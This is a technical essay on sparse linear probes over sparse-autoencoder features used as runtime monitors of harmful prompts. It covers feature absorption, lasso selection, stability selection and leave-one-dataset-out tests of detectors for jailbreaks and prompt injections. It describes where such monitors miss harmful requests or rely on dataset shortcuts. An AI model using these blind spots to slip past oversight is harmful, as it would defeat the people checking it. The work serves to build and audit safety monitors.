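In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates this with a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, with no general feature left. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a case in a Gemma Scope SAE, which had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase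 "L". They do not consider such splits a problem in themselves, because the resulting features are easy to find. But a sparse probe can use only a few features, and each split means it needs more of them to cover the same concept.

Larger SAEs can also merge concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a small SAE with separate features for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one with nine features for combinations such as "blue square". Predicting a label that depends only on "blue" takes one feature from the small SAE and three from the larger one.

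Feature absorption is harder to notice. The SAE's feature for the child also includes the parent's direction, and its parent feature stays at zero whenever the child is active. Chanin's group reproduced this with four artificial features, the first active in 25% of cases and the others in 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE recovered them exactly. When the second (the child) occurred only together with the first (the parent), the SAE still reconstructed its inputs perfectly, but its child feature pointed along the sum of both directions and its parent feature was zero whenever the child was active. The SAE therefore represented both with one active feature instead of two, and its apparent parent detector missed a fifth of the parent's cases.

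The same thing happens in language models. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to detect tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead, and it included a component of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. A monitor that reads a "weapons" feature could miss "grenade" in the same way, unless it uses max pooling and another word in the prompt activates the "weapons" feature.

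A strong enough charge for active features can also remove the children. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare coding $k$ active children separately with using one shared direction. If $\alpha$ is the size of what the shared direction misses for each child, separate features cost $k\lambda$, and the shared one costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$. The shared direction is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

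A probe on such a dictionary could not tell explosives from kitchen knives.

### Do families break the irrepresentable condition?

The irrepresentable condition can fail even in a dictionary without holes. Suppose "weapons" has three child features, explosives, firearms and kitchen knives. Each child is active on 2% of prompts, never two at once, and "weapons" is active whenever any of them is. The label depends equally on explosives and firearms, and not on kitchen knives. Regressing "weapons" on the two relevant children, with everything standardised, gives coefficients of about 0.58 each. Their total is 1.15, above the condition's limit of 1, so the lasso selects "weapons" first and doesn't select exactly the right pair at any penalty. More generally, if $m$ out of $M$ equally common and fairly rare children are relevant, the total is about $m/\sqrt{M}$, so the condition fails once $m$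 exceeds $\sqrt{M}$.

Absorption weakens these correlations, but it also leaves gaps where the parent feature should be active and isn't. In Chanin's artificial example, the true parent and child features have a correlation of 0.40 and perpendicular directions. The SAE's versions of them have a correlation of −0.11, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Similar directions are therefore a poor guide to which features the lasso will confuse, because a probe uses feature strengths, and two features with similar directions may never be active together.

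Dictionary size may matter less than these examples suggest. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger one. Parent features that had weakened when a more specific feature appeared also recovered in larger SAEs. With 512 features, a detector for inputs starting with "a" caught 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048, it caught 24% because "ab" now had its own feature, but the "a" detector's F1 rose again at much larger sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features had caused it.

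Chanin's group, by contrast, concluded that changing a sparse autoencoder's size or sparsity would not be enough to remove absorption. Their evidence deserves more weight here because it comes from the token-by-token activations that a runtime monitor would read. If larger dictionaries do recover parent and child features together, they are easier to interpret, but the lasso again has to handle parent features whose activations resemble those of their children.

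### How many examples does a rare feature have?

A feature that is zero on nearly every prompt leaves little to learn from. Take a training set that is half harmful, and a feature that is active at constant strength on a share $q$ of the prompts, all of them harmful. Its correlation with the label is $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. With a standardised label and noise of standard deviation 1, this correlation has to exceed the penalty of about $\sqrt{2\ln p/n}$ that keeps out irrelevant features. For small $q$, the feature therefore survives only if

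$$nq > 2\ln p$$

The left side is the number of prompts on which the feature is active. With 131,072 features, the right side is about 24, regardless of the training set's size. If only three quarters of the prompts that activate the feature are harmful, its correlation halves and the required number of prompts rises to about 94.

How often features are active varies widely in real dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives its artificial features rates from 40% down to 1 in 2,000, to mimic the power laws common in natural data. If a feature is active in 1 in 2,000 prompts, getting 24 active examples takes about 47,000 prompts. The 4,046 training prompts of Smith and colleagues would contain about two such examples. Deliberately collecting harmful prompts raises the rate of features linked to common harms, but does little for features linked to harms that the collectors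 rarely include.

With a lower penalty, the lasso would select the rare feature but also some irrelevant ones. If half the prompts are harmful and 16,384 irrelevant features are each active on ten prompts, about 16 of them will be active only on harmful prompts by chance.

### Is there a short list to find?

The lasso's assumption of a small true support may also fail. Smith and colleagues found that their sparse probes transferred less well to new jailbreaks than dense probes did. They offered four possible explanations and guessed that a mix of them applies.

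Even for a perfect SAE, harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. It may depend on the values of whoever writes the labelling rules, although the researchers were then surprised that dense probes generalised so well. If harmful intent is not a simple function of a few concepts, better selection cannot produce a correct short list of features, because none exists.

Alternatively, the concept is simple but the SAE represents its parts badly. Absorption is one possible cause, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe another in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose two concepts share one dimension and point in opposite directions. If their true strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, the activation contains only the difference, 0.2, and the SAE outputs strengths of 0.2 and 0. They prove that, for superposed features with this kind of geometry, an optimal SAE recovers the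 true strengths in general only when the features are so sparse that two are hardly ever active at once. Their model omits biases and the sparsity penalty, so it shows how strengths can be lost but doesn't measure how often this happens in a language model.

The dictionary may also lack parts of the concept, which forces the probe to approximate them with other features. Leask and colleagues tested for gaps by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Many of the added features improved the smaller SAEs' reconstructions, so they carried information the smaller SAEs had lacked.

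The remaining explanation is that the SAE represents shortcuts just as well as the true signal. In that case, all of the lasso's conditions can hold, because the shortcut belongs to the support in the training data. The lasso correctly selects the shortcut, but the monitor still fails on other data.

### Experiments with known features

Separating these explanations requires knowing the true features. SynthSAEBench therefore uses artificial activations of 768 numbers, built from 16,384 known features that are correlated and grouped into families. It trains several kinds of SAE with 4,096 features each. The best was the Matryoshka SAE, whose training also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations well on its own, which encourages general features. Its features detected the true features with a mean F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for dense logistic regressions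 on the raw activations.

Part of this gap comes from how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured it. They scored each SAE feature alone and counted any value above zero as a detection, while the dense probes had labels, tuned thresholds and only the 4,096 most common features to detect. A sparse probe with several features and a tuned threshold might well score above 0.88. Still, the benchmark represents every concept as a linear direction, so nonlinear concepts cannot explain the SAEs' errors. The researchers also deliberately made the dictionaries too small, as they believe real ones are. At most a quarter of the true features can have an SAE feature of their own, which encourages SAE features that mix several true ones.

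*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes and SAEs on new combinations of known concepts. The concept to be detected was active only alongside one half of the other concepts in the training data, and appeared with the other half in the test data. A probe can do well in training by tracking the concepts that usually appear with the target. Both linear probes and SAEs failed on the new combinations.

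Sparse coding did better. It replaces the SAE's encoder, which computes all strengths in one pass, with a separate lasso problem for every activation $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{h}}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{x} - W\mathbf{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert \mathbf{h}\rVert_1$$

The columns of $W$ are the dictionary's directions, and the solution $\mathbf{h}$ contains their strengths. With the true dictionary, accuracy on new combinations was about 97% even with 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary learned from data, it was 92% on problems with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for linear probes. With more concepts, dictionary learning failed and the advantage disappeared. Running sparse coding on an SAE's own dictionary barely helped, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the SAE's poor performance more to the dictionary's directions than to the encoder.

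In a further test on Gemma 2 2B with eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, dense probes 95.6% and SAE features 94.6%. The test sets came from the same sources as the training data, so sparse coding's advantage on new combinations remains unproven for language models.

### What the identifiability theorems require

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it, up to the order and sign of its features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs trained on the same distribution find nearly the same directions and strengths under four conditions:

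- Both make accurate copies of almost every activation.
- Features that occur in the same activation, or in any two activations taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions. This is an approximate form of the restricted isometry property.
- Features occur in varied combinations.
- The strengths within each combination vary enough.

While checking the proof with the Lean proof assistant, they found their original version of the last condition too weak and repaired it.

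Families of parent and child features break the condition on combinations, which requires that two activations can share any given feature and no other. If "weapons" is always active when "explosives" is, two activations that share "explosives" must also share "weapons". Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for simple families, which guarantees recovery of when each feature is active but not of its exact direction. Their theorems also require a feature, or its family, to be more common, by a constant factor, than all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary combined. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, the theorems guarantee recovery of only on the order of 256 features for a dictionary of 65,536. Simulations recovered far more, but the theorems don't guarantee recovery of a feature for a rare harm.

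Even full identifiability would mean only that repeated training runs would recover the same features. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that these features are the model's true concepts, or that the result holds outside the training distribution.

### Which conditions can an operator check?

| Condition | Check on real data | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features do not imitate relevant ones | Treat the selected features as the true support and compute the irrepresentable condition's total for every other feature | Whether the selected features are the true ones |
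| One feature per concept | Add features one at a time and look for a jump in F1 of more than 0.03 | Whether the new feature is a split or a different part of the concept |
| No holes | Find cases that a dense probe gets right while all selected features are zero | Cases that the dense probe also misses |
| Enough examples | Count the prompts on which each feature is active | How common the feature will be in use |
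| Nothing missing from the dictionary | Compare a dense probe on the SAE's copies with one on the raw activations | Whether the surviving information has a feature of its own |
| Nearly perpendicular directions | Measure the cosine similarities of features that occur together | Combinations absent from the data |

The F1 threshold comes from Chanin and colleagues, and *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it too. To confirm that a hole is absorption, Chanin's group set other features to zero and measured the effect on the model's answer. In Gemma 2 2B this worked only up to layer 17, because by then the model had moved the spelling information to a later token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) omits this step and counts a case as full absorption if the main features are nearly zero and the largest other contributor supplies at least 40% of the activation's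 component along the dense probe's direction.

To check perpendicularity, Nelson and colleagues sum each feature's squared cosine similarities with the others in its group. The sum averaged 0.18 for a standard SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model, compared with about 0.10 for random directions. An SAE trained with a penalty on this sum reached 0.11, but its sparse-probing accuracy was no better. The full restricted isometry property covers every possible combination of features, and checking it is computationally intractable.

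A simulation can test several of these conditions at once. The operator keeps the real feature strengths, generates artificial labels from the selected features and their weights, reruns the selection and counts how often it returns the same list. If it rarely does, the selection is unreliable even when a short true list exists. A good result is weaker evidence, because the simulation assumes that real harm depends on a few features in the dictionary.

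## What does stability selection guarantee?

An operator can also run the selection on the real labels many times, each time with a different random half of the training data. Features selected only because of a few unusual prompts should then appear in fewer runs than better-supported ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann formalized this procedure as stability selection and proved a limit on how many irrelevant features it selects.

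The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half over a range of penalties, from one so high that it selects nothing down to a chosen minimum. Record which features it selects at each penalty.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each feature and each penalty, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of halves on which the lasso selected the feature.
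5. Keep every feature whose highest frequency over all the penalties reaches a cut-off, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

When there are more features than examples, stability selection takes about 25 times as much computation as one lasso on the full data, or roughly three times as much as tenfold cross-validation. On the vitamin data, the first four genes to stand out were all among the six that had not been shuffled.

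Stability selection can use any selection method in place of the lasso, provided the operator reruns the whole method on each half-sample. If an operator ranks features by class means on the full dataset and resamples only the later regression, every half-sample starts from the same shortlist, so some of the agreement is automatic. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding patterns in DNA sequences, reruns the procedure that produced its final model on 100 half-samples and sets it to select about the same number of features each time.

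### The bound on false selections

Let $V$ be the number of irrelevant features in the final set, $q$ the average number of features that the lasso selects on one half at any penalty in the range, $p$ the size of the dictionary, and $\pi$ the cut-off (no longer the share of harmful requests). For cut-offs above one half, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

With 16,384 features and 50 selected per run, the average number of false selections is at most 2,500 / (0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.19, at a cut-off of 0.9. At a cut-off of 0.6, the limit is about 0.76. Because this limits the number of false selections and not their share of the list, up to a fifth of the list could be false selections on average if only four features survive at 0.6.

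Shah and Samworth (2011) gave a short proof of the bound in *Variable selection with error control*. Suppose we split the data at random into two disjoint halves, and the lasso selects feature $j$ on a random half with probability $p_j$. The two halves are independent, so the lasso selects the feature on both with probability $p_j^2$. Suppose we repeat this for 50 pairs and the lasso selects a feature on 90 of the 100 halves. The 10 misses affect at most 10 pairs, so the lasso selected the feature on both halves of at least 40 pairs, a share of 0.8. In general, a feature with a selection frequency of at least $\pi$ has a share of at least $2\pi-1$. This share is never negative and averages $p_j^2$, so by Markov's inequality it reaches $2\pi-1$ with probability at most $p_j^2/(2\pi-1)$. If $p_j$ is at most $q/p$ for every irrelevant feature, summing these probabilities over the dictionary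 gives the bound.

The guarantee therefore depends on the lasso selecting each irrelevant feature no more often than the average feature, which in this example means on at most 0.3% of halves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann derive this from two assumptions. The first, which is easy to accept, is that the lasso is no more prone to picking irrelevant features than random guessing would be. The second is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would not change the probability of any selection. They concede that the second assumption is stronger than one would wish.

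SAE features are unlikely to be exchangeable, because they differ widely in how often they activate and in how closely they resemble the relevant features. The theorem counts a feature as false if its true weight is zero once all the other features are known. In the lock example, "household tools" is false, yet with enough data the lasso keeps selecting it. That one feature brings the expected number of false selections to about 1, about five times the supposed limit of 0.19.

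Inactive features cause a different error. Suppose only 2,000 of the 16,384 features activate on the training prompts. The others can never enter the probe, so they shouldn't count towards $p$. Excluding them raises the limit at a cut-off of 0.9 from 0.19 to about 1.6.

### Complementary pairs and tighter bounds

Shah and Samworth removed both assumptions. They draw the halves in complementary pairs, as in the proof, and use 50 pairs by default. Their bound holds for any number of pairs, even one, while the original theorem covers only an average over all possible halves, which nobody can compute for a realistic dataset. They also advise keeping the same proportion of each class in every half, which matters when harmful examples are scarce.

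In exchange, their theorem limits a different quantity, the number of selected features that the lasso would pick on a random half of the data with a probability of at most $q/p$, whether or not those features are relevant. The lasso picks "household tools" with high probability, so that feature isn't counted and can enter the probe without violating the bound. Shah and Samworth argue that no stronger guarantee is possible, because stability selection depends entirely on the method it repeats.

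The bounds are also loose, which leads operators to set the procedure too strictly. In *Integrated Path Stability Selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) simulated 200 examples with 1,000 features, 20 of them relevant. A cross-validated lasso selected about 14 relevant features but also more than 50 irrelevant ones. The older versions of stability selection usually selected no irrelevant features but found few of the relevant ones.

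Their alternative changes step 5. The original keeps a feature if its frequency reaches the cut-off at any penalty, while the integrated version averages the feature's frequencies over the whole range of penalties. The cubic version first converts each frequency $f$ to $(2f-1)^3$, or to zero if $f$ is below one half, so a feature gains most from being selected consistently over many penalties. The user sets only the number of false selections to tolerate. On 62 colon tissue samples with 1,908 genes and a tolerance of half a false selection, the original method selected 1 gene and the cubic version selected 16.

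The table gives the limits on false selections for 16,384 features, with 50 selected per run, 50 pairs and a single penalty. The middle row is a bound by Shah and Samworth. For the cubic version, the threshold is the score of a feature with a frequency of 0.9 or 0.6.

| Bound | At 0.9 | At 0.6 | What it assumes about irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19 | 0.76 | The lasso selects each on at most a share $q/p$ of halves |
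| Unimodal | 0.07 | 0.40 | Also, the share of pairs on which both halves select the feature has a distribution with one peak |
| Integrated, cubic | 0.0001 | 0.008 | Also, selection on up to six halves of one dataset is no likelier than $q/p$ multiplied by itself once per half |

The last assumption is doubtful for rarely active features, because halves from different pairs overlap. A feature that matches the label by luck in the whole dataset will match it in nearly every half.

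In the earlier example of 16,384 irrelevant features, each active on ten prompts, about 16 were active only on harmful prompts by chance. Suppose a crude method looks at half of the prompts and selects every feature that is active only on harmful ones in that half. About 900 features pass on a typical half, but those 16 pass on practically every half, so their selection frequency is close to 1. The original bound allows for this, since it permits about 60 false selections at a threshold of 0.9 with 900 selections per run. The cubic bound would permit only 0.06, far fewer than the 16 that occur. In Melikechi and Miller's simulations, the number of false selections stayed near the target, but the features were not rarely active like these. With SAE features, keeping $q$ small is safer than relying on the cubic bound.

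### Irrelevant features that keep coming back

Resampling changes which prompts the lasso uses but leaves the correlations between features almost unchanged. So an irrelevant feature that violates the irrepresentable condition in the full dataset will usually violate it in each half too.

*2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026) measured the effect with 100 examples and 1,000 features. Five features were relevant, and ten irrelevant ones resembled them closely enough to violate the condition, with a total of 1.15. The lasso selected the ten irrelevant features on 47% of halves on average and the four weaker relevant features on 56%. These frequencies are so close that it would be hard to choose a cut-off between them, even for someone who knew which features were relevant.

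Meinshausen and Bühlmann's own remedy is the randomised lasso. In each run, it multiplies each feature's penalty by a random factor between 1 and $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. A single run is not useful on its own, but when there are many, the imitators lose their advantage in some of them.

In the lock example, suppose each factor is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The lasso can now exclude "household tools" if its factor is greater than 0.6 times the sum of the two relevant features' factors. This happens when the factor of "household tools" is 2 and the other two factors aren't both 2, which has a probability of 3/8. With unlimited data and a base penalty of 0.1, the lasso therefore selects the two relevant features in every run and "household tools" in 62.5% of runs. Stability selection removes "household tools" at a cut-off of 0.9 but keeps it at 0.6.

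Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that stability selection with the randomised lasso finds the right features without the irrepresentable condition, as long as no small group of features is close to redundant and the relevant weights are large enough. With this method, all six intact genes in the vitamin data ranked ahead of every shuffled one. But the theorem requires at least seven relevant features and an $\alpha$ below about 0.12, while Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2 to 0.8 in practice. It also shows only that some sufficiently high cut-off works, without giving its value. In the simulations for *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie and colleagues found that drawing new random penalties for each half performed very poorly, and they used one random draw for all halves instead.

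The 2026 method resamples the examples and also adds random noise to the feature values. At a moderate noise level, the average frequency of the ten imitators fell from 47% to 9%. On average, the noise acts like the squared penalty in an elastic net, and Nouraie and colleagues found that a plain elastic net without noise removed the imitators too. But the squared penalty can also make selection worse, and it does not help in the lock example.

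### Vote splitting

Stability selection can also lose good features. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, analysed a label that depends on a hidden quantity $Z$ and a separate feature $X_3$:

$$y = \beta_Z Z + X_3 + \varepsilon$$

The weight $\beta_Z$ is slightly above 1, so $Z$ is the stronger signal. In place of $Z$, the data contain two near-copies, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to $Z$ plus a little independent noise. Once the lasso has selected one copy, the other has almost nothing left to explain, so $X_3$ enters next. Which copy enters first depends on small random variations in the sample.

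Faletto and Bien proved that, as the dataset grows, the first two features to enter are either $X_1$ and $X_3$ or $X_2$ and $X_3$, each with a probability approaching one half. If each run keeps the first two features, the selection frequencies approach 0.5 for each copy and 1 for $X_3$. $X_3$ therefore ranks above both copies, even though either copy alone predicts the label better. With a cut-off of 0.6, stability selection discards both copies and keeps only $X_3$, whereas the ordinary lasso would have kept one copy.

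The proof requires more than about 44,000 examples in each half, far more than most probes have, so simulations are better evidence for small datasets. In one simulation with 200 examples, Faletto and Bien used ten copies of the hidden quantity, each with a correlation of 0.9 to it, along with ten weaker relevant features and 80 irrelevant ones. Stability selection chose the copies less often than many of the weaker features, and for most probe sizes its features predicted worse than those chosen by the plain lasso.

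Feature splitting does not always produce such copies. Separate features for commas and periods activate on different tokens and carry different information, so the lasso may keep both. But pooling can hide such differences. For example, features for "burglar" and "lock pick" respond to different words, but with max pooling they may be active on almost the same prompts.

An auditor should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from a feature's absence. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) warns that a feature outside the stable set may still be informative. For example, "break-ins" may be missing from the list only because several features represent break-ins.

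### Selecting clusters, or fixing the order

To fix this, Faletto and Bien group correlated features into clusters and count a cluster as selected on a half of the data whenever the lasso selects at least one of its members. In their example, the cluster of two copies then has a selection frequency close to 1 and no longer ranks below $X_3$. The probe uses a weighted average of the cluster's members. Faletto and Bien offer three weightings: equal weights, weights proportional to each member's own selection frequency, or all the weight on the member with the highest frequency.

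Averaging the copies reduces noise, and the best weights are inversely proportional to each copy's noise variance. Weighting by selection frequency can approximate this without knowing the variances, because the lasso tends to select less noisy copies more often. Giving all the weight to one copy leaves the fewest features to audit, but a new dataset may change which copy is chosen.

The false-selection bound also applies to clusters of features. Grouping 16,384 features into 4,000 clusters, with 50 clusters selected per run, raises the bound from 0.19 to 0.78 at a cut-off of 0.9. The operator also has to supply the clusters. If an operator grouped the three features in the lock example because they correlate at 0.6, the cluster would pass every time, and its average would include "household tools". Clustering works best for features that mean nearly the same thing, and someone has to check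 that they do.

The Stable Lasso of Nouraie and colleagues breaks ties in a fixed way instead. It ranks the features with a method that adjusts for their correlations, then multiplies the $r$-th feature's penalty by $1-1/r$. The top feature therefore has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty and the tenth has 90% of it. In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 features in five highly correlated groups, it selected the relevant features more accurately than the ordinary, adaptive and randomised lassos at every cut-off.

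Part of its stability comes from using the same ranking in every half, computed once from the full dataset. Nouraie and colleagues point out that fixed weights can just as well stabilise the choice of irrelevant features. In the same simulations, an adaptive lasso that took its weights from an ordinary lasso was the most stable method but had very poor accuracy. Sharing a ranking also makes the two halves of a pair dependent, so the proof of the false-selection bound no longer applies.

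### Scoring stability

The simplest score for comparing two selections is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both divided by the number in either. If two runs select five features each and share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, objected that this score does not correct for chance. Two random selections of five features from ten would share 2.5 on average, while two from a dictionary of 16,384 would almost never share any. Their index takes a table with one row per run and one column per feature, with a 1 where the run selected the feature and a 0 elsewhere:

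$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}s_j^2}{\frac{\bar k}{p}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{p}\right)}$$

Here $s_j^2$ is the sample variance of column $j$, and $\bar k$ is the average number of features per run. The denominator is the average variance we would expect if each run selected its features at random. Identical selections score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

In the example, four features appear in only one of the two runs. Each of their columns has a variance of 0.5 and all other columns have a variance of zero, so the total is 2. With ten features to choose from, the index is 1 − 0.2/0.25 = 0.2. With 16,384, it is 0.6. The Jaccard overlap is 0.43 in both cases.

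Nogueira and colleagues call values below 0.4 poor and values above 0.75 excellent, using a scale that statisticians developed for agreement between human raters. They also provide confidence intervals, which are useful when an operator can do only a few runs. When a handful of features are selected from a full dictionary, the chance correction hardly matters, and the index is close to the average share of features that the runs have in common. The correction matters much more if a ranking has already cut the candidates to a few dozen.

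Both scores treat near-copies as unrelated features. If one run selects $X_1$ and the next selects its near-copy $X_2$, both scores count the switch as a complete change, although the two probes would raise almost the same alarms. An operator who sees a low score should also compare the probes' outputs on the same prompts. Even if the outputs match, the labels may need to be audited again, because near-copies that agree on the training data can differ on other data.

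Retraining the SAE adds another problem, because feature 7 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 7 in the next. Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, aligns the features from different training runs before counting selections. He distinguishes the stability of the selection from the stability of the subspace that the learned features span. The distinction matters for SAEs because *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the share of features stable across seeds ranged from almost none to about 64%, depending on the SAE's sparsity.

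### Stable features can still be shortcuts

The false-selection bounds account for chance variation between samples from one source. They assume that every prompt is drawn independently from the same distribution, which is seldom true of a monitor's future traffic.

Suppose an operator has 4,046 training prompts, half of them harmful, and took most of the harmful ones from a forum whose members rarely use capital letters. A feature for text without capitals is active on 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. In a random half of the data, these shares will seldom change by more than about a percentage point. The lasso will therefore select the feature on essentially every half, with or without random penalties, and the stability index will be excellent. Adding more prompts from the same forum would make the selection even more stable.

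This capitalization feature is not a false selection under any bound, because it belongs to the support in these data. But a probe that relies on it will miss harmful requests with ordinary capitalization.

Resampling can expose such a shortcut if the operator leaves out whole sources instead of random prompts. Without the forum in the training data, the capitals feature no longer correlates with harm and should not be selected. This method requires several sources of harmful prompts and a record of where each prompt came from, and it won't expose a shortcut that all the sources share.

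## Are the same features selected again with new data or a retrained autoencoder?

An operator may retrain a sparse probe with new prompts, a new SAE or both. New prompts can change which features predict harm, and a new SAE changes which features are available.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts by leaving whole sources of data out of training. The benchmark has 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The malicious ones (47%) include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the emails, code or tool results that an AI agent processes. The harmless ones include business emails and everyday questions.

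Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, then held out each dataset in turn, training a probe on the rest and testing it on the one held out. The dense probe read one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, and 0.912 on the held-out datasets. A probe on all 131,072 features of an SAE reached 0.838 on the held-out datasets. For dense probes on three other models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points from ordinary cross-validation to the held-out datasets.

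Part of the reason is how such benchmarks are built. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so in these any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. A classifier on the SAE features identified the correct dataset out of 18 for 96.6% of prompts, and one on the raw activations did so for 89.1%. But the dense probe's accuracy also fell, by 12.5 points, on five datasets with a fair mix of malicious and harmless prompts.

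Results varied widely between datasets. The dense probe detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, but only 42.8% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had helped the probe detect the other. The SAE probe did worst on BIPIA, a large set of injections in emails, code and tables, where its accuracy was 26.1% and the dense probe's was 63.1%. The SAE probe's overall accuracy was 7.3 points lower than the dense probe's, and BIPIA accounts for 5.3 of those points. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe did better than the dense one, with 76.2% against 68.3%, so the dense probe's advantage on Llama doesn't hold for every model.

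These accuracies also come with many false alarms. At a threshold where the dense probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts, it caught 46% of direct harmful requests, 20% of jailbreaks and 12% of password extractions. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1% of alarms would be correct, even at the 46% detection rate.

### How much weight does a feature keep?

To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each SAE feature's weight in the full probe, $w_j$, with its weight when dataset $i$ was missing, $w_j^{(-i)}$. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

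$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.25, even if it is otherwise steady. A negative retention means the weight changed sign. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) in Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share of shortcuts was 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

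Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were about as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, which a simple count would have revealed. The other six were clearly more common in malicious prompts and looked like good detectors, but one of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

Some of these features may not deserve to be called shortcuts, because the 28% includes every feature that depends heavily on one source, whether for good reasons or bad. For example, only two of the datasets contain password extraction, and the smaller has just 114 prompts, so a feature that correctly detects password extraction would lose most of its weight without the larger dataset. That larger dataset accounts for six of the shortcuts. Retention is also a worst case over 18 trials. On average, the weights with one dataset missing had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the original weights,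 and 179 of the 200 largest weights never changed sign.

The evidence also applies only indirectly to sparse selection. Fomin's probe uses every feature, with a squared (L2) penalty instead of the lasso penalty, so it never drops a feature. A change in the data that halves a feature's weight in this probe could make a sparse probe select a different feature.

A probe that reads every feature can also lose some of them with little effect. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. For this reason, Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets. A ten-feature probe has far fewer features that could make up for a lost one. Among the 20 features with the largest weights, 25% were shortcuts. At that rate, two or three of the ten features listed in a monitor's documentation would depend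 on a single dataset.

Fewer shortcuts do not guarantee better detection. When Fomin read the SAE features four tokens later, at the end of the prompt template, the share of shortcuts rose from 30% to 46%, but the average AUROC on the mixed datasets also rose, from 0.867 to 0.904.

### Seven repairs and a weighted explanation

Fomin tried seven standard ways to make the probes depend less on individual datasets. The table gives the change in the overall score on left-out datasets.

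| Repair | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to guess the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 |
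| Set the 22 shortcuts in Gemma-3-27B to zero | +0.7 |

None of the repairs came close to closing the gap, and the first also varied a lot between runs. The second failure is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions lowered the score by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to also carry some of the information about harm. Removing them raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent.

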